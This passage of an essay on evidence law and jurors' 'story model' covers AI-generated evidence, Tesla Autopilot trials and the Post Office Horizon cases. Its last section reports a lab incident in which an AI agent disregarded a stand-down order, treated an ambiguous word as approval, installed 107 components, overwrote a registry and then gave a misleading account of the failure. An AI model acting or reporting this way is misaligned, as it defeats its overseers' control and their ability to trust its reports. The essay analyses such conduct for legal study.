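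Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The supplier's lawyer can use the story model to argue that jurors may give the reply far more weight than its uncertain link to Friday's events deserves, because it supplies, in the first person, the goal missing from their story. But the word "substantially" favours admission, and a judge who shares this concern can still admit the reply with a warning to the jury.

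The bakery must also authenticate each item by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the bakery says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify an electronic record in writing instead of coming to court. The firm's IT contractor could certify the log entry this way. If the software had signed its entries or linked them together, the other side would have difficulty arguing that someone had altered the entry.

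Authentication establishes much less about the reply. The manager can truthfully testify that she typed the question and that those words appeared on her screen. That makes the transcript a genuine record of Monday's exchange, but the answer in it may still be a false account of Friday's. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal committee that drafts evidence rules, similarly writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. Authenticity and reliability overlap in Rule 901(b)(9), which refers to an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how courts have applied that provision and responds to the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's call to abolish it.

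The supplier might also claim that the transcript is a fake. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) covers claims that someone fabricated evidence with generative AI. The challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, listed missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody as evidence that could support such a challenge.

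The committee has not proposed this rule for adoption, because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey that drew 931 responses from federal judges, fifteen said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The question didn't cover chat transcripts, so the answers don't show how often litigants dispute them.

### Why a machine's words are usually not hearsay

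Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The rules generally exclude it because the jury cannot watch the speaker answer questions under oath. But Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant claimed that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution offered a satellite image on which Google Earth had placed a marker at the coordinates of the arrest, north of the border. A federal appeals court held that an automatically placed marker is not hearsay, because a program makes the assertion without a person's involvement. The court said that concerns about the program's accuracy fall under the authentication rules.

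By that reasoning, Friday's log entry is not hearsay either, which seems sensible because cross-examining a line of code would achieve nothing. The same reasoning also lets in Monday's reply, even though it is worded like testimony. If a human clerk had deleted the folder and told the manager why, the supplier could object that the clerk should come to court and answer questions. The supplier can't make that objection when the explanation comes from software.

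Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017) describes this gap. She argues that some machine output resembles testimony because its value depends on whether the jury can trust the machine, which can mislead through its design, its inputs or the way someone operates it. She considers the hearsay rule a poor remedy because a machine cannot take an oath or be cross-examined. Roth proposes substitutes such as letting the other side test the system and disclosing its earlier outputs. In the deleted-files case, that would mean letting the supplier's opponents question the same version of the agent many times and compare its answers.

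No current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit, writes Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would close this gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. He argues that people are the most complex machines of all, and that the law already has a framework for deciding when a witness may repeat what a person said. The committee takes the opposite view. According to Furman, the hearsay rule probably does not apply because its remedy is cross-examination, which an AI process cannot undergo.

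Bellin's proposal would not exclude everything an AI system generates, because hearsay has many exceptions. Rule 803(3), for example, admits a person's statement of a present intention or plan, but generally not a statement of memory offered to prove the thing remembered. That distinction would probably separate Friday's reasoning trace from Monday's reply, although the two kinds of text are easy to confuse. The trace, in which the agent wrote that deleting the folder would complete the request, resembles a statement of intention, while the reply resembles a statement of memory.

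The business records exception would not do much to get the reply admitted either. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave his railway a statement after a crossing accident and died before trial. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railway. An agent's answer to "why did you do that?", asked after a customer's files have vanished, has much the same weakness. The bakery might still get the reply in against the firm if a court treated the software as the firm's agent in the legal sense, since a party generally cannot object to its own agent's statements as hearsay.

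The hearsay exceptions do not solve the problem of faithfulness. People who announce a plan usually have some access to it, which is part of the case for admitting what they say. We cannot assume that a model has similar access when it produces a trace, so a court that admits the trace as a statement of intention could be relying on a reason that does not apply.

### The reliability test and proposed Rule 707

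The rules are stricter for experts. Under Rule 702, the party who calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether the method can be tested and how often it errs.

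Suppose the bakery hires an engineer to test the effect of the manager's wording, with two hundred runs using "old files" and two hundred using "old drafts". She would have to explain how closely her setup matched the firm's. The other side could repeat the experiment and question her about the differences. She could also read Monday's reply while preparing her opinion. Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably do so, but it strictly limits what they can disclose to the jury.

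If the manager repeats the reply, nobody has to show any of this. The committee drafted Rule 707 for that situation. Its report describes facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The committee published one version for comment and then rewrote it.

| | Published August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | A product of artificial intelligence, on the same condition |
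| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out |
| Is an expert necessary? | No express requirement | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | None | Reasonable notice |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof |

The new draft would not cover Friday's log entry, because ordinary code wrote it and a witness who had watched the folder disappear could describe that without any expertise. The draft would cover the reply, because an AI system produced it and a person explaining why a language model issued a command would be giving an expert opinion. The bakery would then normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the reply.

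The draft's explanatory note makes this difficult. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have had access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, the judge should usually exclude the output, but a party can overcome this with studies that show a low error rate. For the reply, those studies would need to compare the agent's stated reasons with what actually changed its behaviour, and an agent that is very accurate at bookkeeping could still fail that test.

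Much of the criticism of the first version concerned its scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated". According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Other critics expected it to favour litigants who can afford technical experts. The Justice Department, which in May 2025 cast the only vote against publication, thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative need.

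The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which supported the rule, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics warned that the rule would invite parties to dispense with human experts. Roth replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. She had also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would have addressed the complaint about printouts.

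Roth's reply seems right about the bakery's case, where the manager could repeat the agent's explanation under today's rules without any reliability test beyond the general ones. The redraft also answers much of the objection about scope. It does less to answer the objection about cost, because an expert who can explain a supplier's model will be expensive to hire, while the supplier already employs several.

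Neither version is in force. On 7 May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to recommend action for the time being and agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment if it went forward. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, left the proposal for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The advisory committee arranged to hear from technologists in October. Before that meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks mainly for corporate defendants, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials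 as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Experts who use AI to write their opinions

Courts have more experience with human experts who include AI-generated text in their own opinions. Rule 702 plainly applies to these experts, and whether the judge admits their opinions depends on how much of the reasoning they can defend.

A federal court in New York allowed the plaintiff's expert to testify in a product-liability suit over a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, even though he had used ChatGPT to confirm his view that a safer design existed. The judge found no sign that the expert had used ChatGPT to give his report false authority, or that it had made his testimony less reliable, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert’s Opinion as to a Safer Design*. The judge was more bothered by the expert's habit of exaggerating, and told the plaintiff's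 lawyer to restrain him in front of the jury.

A federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) after it turned out to cite articles that did not exist. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall what he had asked it. The New York state judge tried a similar calculation on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) write in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that the consequences of such mistakes range from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion.

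The best-known case reached a jury in Texas in 2026. A 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, killed three people. Survivors sued 3M, which maintained the factory's gas detection system, and 3M paid an engineering expert $90,000 for a thirty-page report on the cause. At the expert's deposition, the questioning under oath before trial, a lawyer for the survivors asked about a five-page document that looked AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) recounts that the deposition stopped for three hours while the expert collected 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs.

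The logs contained an instruction to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at watson grinding". The expert had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to testify about how he had used the software. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to an announcement by the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026).

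The story model suggests a neat explanation for this. The report was supposed to explain the explosion, but the logs gave jurors a second story, about how the report was produced. The expert's own words made the goal in that story obvious. A juror who accepted that story could disregard the report without finding an engineering error.

That reading goes further than the evidence. None of the accounts of the trial includes the jurors' reasons, and 3M had already lost two similar cases over the same explosion. The company denies responsibility and plans to appeal. The jury might have reached the same figure if the expert had written every word himself. The case does show, as Koebler (2026) points out in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, that the prompts behind an expert's report can be open to discovery. Here the expert's prompts were the useful record because they showed what he had wanted the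 software to produce.

### Disclosure duties and presumptions elsewhere

The federal rules require the party offering evidence to do most of the work of getting it admitted. This is little help to a claimant whose opponent holds the records. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding crash data.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses the problem through disclosure. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if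 technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

A presumption of this kind can decide a case without anyone explaining why the system acted as it did. If the bakery were a company, it could not use the presumption, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive, which also does not cover data used for professional purposes. A family that lost its photographs to the same agent could use it.

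Before any dispute reaches a judge, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that tidies a bookkeeper's files would probably not count as high-risk.

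English criminal law shows the risk of trusting machine records too readily. Until 2000, the prosecution had to prove that a computer was working properly before it could rely on the computer's records. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts applied a common-law presumption that the computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Over the same period, the Post Office and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions of people who ran local branches, often based on shortfalls reported by the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

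In the Post Office prosecutions, the Horizon records supplied the story's action and loss, and prosecutors supplied its goal by alleging dishonesty. A branch manager who suspected a bug had to produce evidence of it from a system that only the Post Office and its contractor could inspect. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. Like an AI's account of itself, a numerical record with no stated motive can support a false story, particularly if the law discourages anyone from testing it.

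### A reliable source and a good story

Courts look most favourably on an explanation if the other side can test it, someone can trace it to a known source, and a person is available to answer questions about it. None of these conditions depends on how gripping the story is.

In the deleted-files case, the engineer's experiment best meets these tests, but it is awkward to use in a story. She can testify that the agent deleted the folder in, say, 160 of 200 runs, and that changing one word cut the number to 12. Jurors would still have to apply those frequencies to what happened on a single Friday afternoon, and the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed made little use of counterfactuals about how a model responds to its inputs. Monday's reply fits the episode schema perfectly but does badly on every test.

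The difference is only partial, because Rule 702 requires expert evidence to help the fact-finder, and a causal finding is more helpful if the expert can show where it fits in the sequence of events. The engineer could use the log and the transcript to place her result in an account of that afternoon. The lawyers could then argue about it as they would about any other link in a story.

The current US rules can also make it harder to admit the kind of evidence their tests favour. An engineer who ran four hundred trials has to defend her method before the jury hears her evidence, while the manager can repeat one sentence from her screen with far less scrutiny. If the story model is right about what persuades jurors, they will also find the less scrutinised evidence easier to believe.

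Rulings on admissibility also affect the other side's story, which can seem to cover all the evidence only because the judge excluded the one record it could not explain.

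## Coverage: recorded and missing data in driver-assistance trials

The story model predicts that jurors will prefer the story that accounts for more of the evidence they have heard, and that they will be less confident in a story that leaves something important unexplained. The order experiment gives this principle little direct support, because it did not vary the amount of evidence.

Lawsuits over driver-assistance systems are a rougher test. A modern car records its speed, pedal positions and much of what its sensors detect, and the manufacturer often holds the records. A story may fail to explain something in those records, such as the driver pressing the accelerator. A record that jurors would expect may also be missing, and each side then has to explain why. Coverage concerns the evidence presented at trial, so a missing record affects it only if someone tells the jury it is missing.

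### The crash on Card Sound Road

The fullest example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what the parties agreed and disagreed about before trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within the lane and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but the automatic steering stayed on.

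The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert and no stated cause. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

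McGee blamed himself at once. He told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking," and "I dropped my phone." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and he believed its systems had malfunctioned.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. They had already settled a separate case with McGee, the driver Tesla blamed, so he was not a defendant.

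### Two stories from one record

Tesla told a short story in which a man speeding in the dark dropped his phone, groped for it with his foot on the accelerator and ran a stop sign. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences. The story has an initiating event, an action and a consequence, and the driver had confirmed nearly all of it within minutes.

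The plaintiffs' story began with Tesla promising too much. About three and a half years before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that radar gave the cars "superhuman sensors". In a commercial, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The company then sold McGee a system that he could switch on where it was not designed to work and that did not make him watch the road. When he looked away, the car detected the obstacle but still drove into it.

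This account is weakest where it connects the promises to McGee. Judge Bloom noted that there was no evidence he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, although McGee thought he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving without using their hands. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, described his state of mind as "My car's got it", though McGee had not testified to that. She supplied a thought for the driver much as jurors in the Johnson study supplied a motive for the defendant. Cummings also conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

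Both sides could find a place for most of the evidence.

| Evidence | In Tesla's story | In the plaintiffs' story |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's call to 911 | He admitted that he caused the crash | He stopped watching because he trusted the car |
| His foot on the accelerator | He was telling the car to go | Autopilot stayed engaged and continued steering |
| The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | Software that only gathered data for future features made the detection | The car registered the danger and neither warned him nor braked |
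| 23 "strikeouts" in three months, when Autopilot locked him out for inattention | He was habitually reckless | Tesla recorded the misuse and let him carry on |
| The manual limited automatic steering to highways and similar roads | He never read the manual | Tesla knew the limits and did not enforce them |

Counting the rows would not show which side should win, because even the best record of the crash supported both. In the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that jurors watched a reconstruction in which the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. McGee's 1,000 feet of clear view would have given him 11 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver had plenty of time, while the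 plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn the driver, and both could be right.

The stories differ more in how hard their explanations are to understand. Tesla said that the detection came from a "shadow mode" that could neither brake nor steer. It added that its emergency braking, like that of other cars in 2019, reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because a wider setting would make cars brake for things that weren't there. This accounts for the evidence, but a juror has to accept that a car can detect a pedestrian with software that isn't connected to its brakes. The plaintiffs' explanation takes one sentence. Coverage doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on whether a story accounts for an item.

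### The file Tesla said it did not have

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the file into a video of what the car was detecting and doing. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla gave them camera footage and some log data but told them it had never received the complete snapshot.

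Judge Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) recounts what happened next. Tesla said it had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the file. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found out that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

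Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker known online as greentheonly found the file. He located the key data within minutes at a Starbucks near Miami airport but did not testify.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as proven, but she refused. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to hide or destroy anything, and she called its failure negligent. The plaintiffs also had all the data about three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused the plaintiffs.

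So jurors did not have to decide the case without the snapshot. The remaining gap was why Tesla had said for so long that it did not have a file that was on its own servers. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that it would "never think about hiding" data that helped its case. Thadani and Siddiqui report that testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team indicated that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's central copy. According to Law360, a manager, David Shoemaker, thought the deletion or loss was probably accidental but did not know how or why it had happened.

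On the missing file, the story model does favour the plaintiffs. Tesla's story about a reckless driver ends with the crash, so it cannot explain why the file was missing. The company needed a second, unrelated story about a failed search, and its own witness could not complete it. Smith later called the episode "the most ridiculous perfect storm you've ever heard". That may well be accurate, but a story that relies on coincidence is less complete. The plaintiffs could explain the missing file by extending their existing story, with a similar motive. In their account, Tesla had oversold its product and then wanted to conceal how it had failed.

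The judge had declined to adopt the version with better coverage. She had applied a demanding test, because a party seeking judgment as a sanction must make a strong showing of bad faith, and jurors were free to disagree. A deliberate cover-up links the evidence more neatly than a clumsy search does, but that does not prove a cover-up happened.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the harm and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

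This verdict does not fit well with a prediction that one side's story wins. Jurors accepted much of what Tesla said about McGee and still found against the company. They may have combined the two accounts into one about a reckless man in an oversold car, which covers more of the evidence than either side's version. This would be consistent with the story model, which concerns the story a juror builds rather than the one a lawyer offers. But the jurors could also have disagreed about who was to blame and compromised on a figure, and the 67 to 33 split fits either explanation.

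The verdict contains few findings of fact. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have been unavailable on that road, that it should have monitored the driver better, and that the car should have braked or warned him. They also argued that Tesla's warnings to drivers were inadequate. Tesla said in its motion that the court could not tell which of these theories the jury had relied on. In a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that jurors made no specific findings about the company's moral culpability.

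Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). On a motion like Tesla's for judgment in its favour, a judge asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the result and does not have to find that the plaintiffs' story is true.

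Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and its supporters filed briefs in July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the technologies the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019, that manufacturers do not have to warn of obvious dangers, and that liability on this scale will discourage companies from adding safety features. Its summary of the case tells the story of the reckless driver and does not mention the snapshot. An advocate on appeal can leave out evidence that had to be explained to the jury if it has no bearing on the alleged legal error.

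Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to order judgment for Tesla or a new trial. Failing that, they want it to eliminate the punitive damages or limit them to three times the net compensation. The size of that cap depends on what "net" means. If it means Tesla's own share, the cap is about $128 million and the punitive award exceeds it. The award would be well below the cap of $387 million that results from using the full compensation of about $129 million, before the reduction for McGee's fault.

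The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). A reversal on legal grounds would not show that jurors had disbelieved the plaintiffs or misunderstood the crash.

### Did the missing data decide the case?

Several people close to the trial think the data dispute influenced the jury. Tesla complains in its motion that the plaintiffs called three witnesses solely on this subject. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects, and refused to give the jury a corrective instruction. Tesla also cites Cummings, who told the press after the verdict that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up much of the data.

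None of these people was in the jury room. Cummings had testified for the winning side. Tesla has a strong reason to say that the data evidence swayed the jury, because a party seeking a new trial over wrongly admitted evidence must show that the evidence probably affected the result. Tesla also points out that jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. The higher figure could reflect anger, as the company suggests, or sympathy for a badly injured man.

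Other explanations of the verdict do not depend on the missing file. The commentators Koopman and Nelson pointed to Tesla's marketing, its monitoring of drivers and the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Marquette University Law School's faculty post *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* concludes that jurors probably accepted the design theories, though it also mentions the data when discussing the punitive damages. It notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes had killed the driver, whereas this one killed a bystander. A jury that blames a dead driver can award his family nothing, but the plaintiffs in this case had done nothing wrong.

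Jurors also heard about other Tesla crashes and about Musk, who provokes strong feelings. According to Law360, the court dismissed one juror after Tesla's lawyers found a TikTok video in which he made hostile comments about Musk.

The actual verdict came from one jury that heard everything at once, so an experiment would be needed to separate some of these influences. Researchers could show mock jurors a condensed version of the trial that included the reconstruction video, and tell only half of them that Tesla had denied having the data. If those jurors assigned Tesla a larger share of the fault than the others did, the denial would have changed how they judged the crash. If they only awarded higher punitive damages, they would have been treating the denial as a separate wrong.

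The cover-up story may have influenced at least one later account of the case. Electrek wrote in its July 2026 article that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. A different judge imposed that sanction in a lawsuit over another fatal crash, as Electrek's earlier article *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit* shows. The trial judge, Judge Bloom, had found insufficient evidence of intent. The error resembles the false memories in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, which followed the story each person had accepted. But it is only one mistake by one outlet, and haste could also explain it.

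### When a gap helps the company

A gap in the data can also hurt plaintiffs. In 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, decided the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Micah Lee's Tesla left a highway east of Los Angeles, hit a tree and caught fire, killing him and seriously injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed Autopilot had been engaged.

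The jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three, the narrowest majority that California allows in a civil case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* nevertheless reports that the jury had "no trouble" finding for Tesla.

The claimants' story was that Autopilot turned the car off the road. Without a record that the system was on, that central action was uncertain. Tesla's story, that a driver who had been drinking left the road, did not depend on such a record, and jurors know from experience that this happens.

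This result fits the prediction about coverage, but the burden of proof could also explain it. The claimants had to show that their account was more likely than not, so a central gap could defeat their claim even if jurors did not think in stories. The Riverside jury also decided whether the car had a manufacturing defect, while the Miami jury considered design and warnings. Comparing the two verdicts therefore can't isolate the effect of missing data.

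The comparison does suggest a more precise prediction. A missing record should harm the side whose story depends on it, unless jurors blame the other side for its absence. Suppose the Friday log in the deleted-files case was deleted because the software routinely clears old entries. The bakery would be in much the same position as the Riverside claimants, unless it could persuade jurors that the firm should have saved the log. If the supplier had a copy but told the bakery it did not, the supplier would be in Tesla's position in Miami.

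Sometimes the recorded data contradict a witness. After a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver's account conflicted with the pedal data the car had recorded. No story can accept both, so a lawyer who relies on one has to explain the other. Perhaps a sensor was faulty, or perhaps the driver confused the pedals or wanted to avoid blame. Jurors must decide which source to believe before they can say how much of the evidence either story covers.

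Most people would probably trust the pedal data, often rightly, but the Post Office prosecutions depended on the same kind of trust in a company's computer records. Jurors who have just learned that a manufacturer wrongly denied having one file may also be more sceptical of its other records, even those unrelated to that file.

### Cases that never reach a jury

Juries have decided only a small number of Autopilot cases, including Benavides and Riverside. Before the Miami verdict, Tesla had won two such trials and settled at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar suits ended in dismissal or settlement. Another driver-assistance case settled in September 2026.

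Settlement distorts the evidence because the parties see the recorded data before they decide whether to go to trial. If the log clearly shows that the driver overrode a working system, the claimant may give up or accept a small sum. If it clearly shows a malfunction, the company has good reason to pay, and it often asks for confidentiality. In the cases that reach trial, each side can usually tell a story that covers the record fairly well.

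Suppose lawyers file a hundred suits. The data clearly favours the company in forty, clearly favours the claimant in another forty, and is ambiguous in the remaining twenty. If all eighty clear cases settle or end early, the public sees only twenty verdicts. Those could split about evenly even if jurors would always choose a story with clearly better coverage. An observer who looked only at verdicts would conclude that coverage hardly matters.

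Some parties also go to trial for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement proposal in the Benavides case, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told the Post that they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know how it had deceived them, including about the data. So the dispute over the missing file is part of the reason the case reached a verdict.

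## Consistency and plausibility: accounts AI systems give of themselves

An agent built on a language model will answer at once when asked why it did or did not do something, whereas nobody could ask Tesla's Autopilot why it did not brake. The agent's answer will usually fill every part of the episode schema, whether or not the stated goal had anything to do with the action.

An account can be consistent, plausible and complete without being faithful, and the story model gives jurors no test for faithfulness. Suppose the agent in the deleted-files case deleted the bakery's folder because an old note in its context said that the firm never keeps files for finished customers. On Monday it tells the manager that it took "old files" to mean everything in the folder. The reply matches the log, sounds reasonable and has no obvious gap. But it omits the note, and without the note the agent would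 not have deleted the receipts. A juror who never hears of the note has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Jurors judge plausibility mostly from their experience of people. An explanation that would sound plausible from a careless clerk will therefore sound plausible from an AI agent, even if nothing like it happened in the software.

### One incident, three accounts

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled routine operations. Another, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the first agent's actions.

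The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new software tool. The first agent recommended installing it immediately, but the second, a reviewer, objected, and the head agreed to wait. The reviewer then ordered the first agent to stand down, and it acknowledged the order. Six hours later, the head sent the first agent an enthusiastic social media thread about the same tool and asked whether it had any insights from the day. The agent answered that the laboratory's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head replied "continué", which he usually used to mean "keep talking".

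The agent announced that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn. Within minutes it had installed 107 components and overwritten the register of the laboratory's 17 existing ones. It also tried to run an administrator command, which the system refused. Then the head noticed and told it to stop.

When he objected that he had approved nothing, the agent admitted that it had misread "continué". The next day it wrote to the reviewer, without prompting, that "the process failed because a necessary dependency" was missing, and suggested finding a better way to manage such dependencies. Later, when the head asked it a series of structured questions, the agent instead described a breach of orders. It said that the article had outweighed the stand-down in its reasoning, and that it had seized on an ambiguous word to do what it had already decided, which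 it called "a classic case of motivated reasoning".

The records can settle some of these statements.

| What the agent said | When | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| The installation failed because other software was missing | Unprompted message | Later steps failed, but 107 components had already been added |
| It lacked administrator's powers | Unprompted message | The system refused its command |
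| It had orders to stand down | Structured questions | The order and its acknowledgement both survive |
| It misread "continué" as approval | When challenged | It claimed approval and started at once, which fits a mistake or a pretext |
| It thought the systems brittle before the article arrived | Structured questions | The day's faults were real, but the published log has this opinion only after the article |
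| The article seemed to cancel the order | Structured questions | Nothing in the records could confirm or refute this |

A juror with the logs could reject the claim that the installation simply failed, but she could not tell from them whether the agent had misunderstood a word or wanted an excuse. She would probably judge wanting an excuse much more harshly. The agent introduced its explanation of why it had ignored the order with "My flawed logic was likely", which is a reason for caution because people talk this way when they reconstruct a decision rather than remember it.

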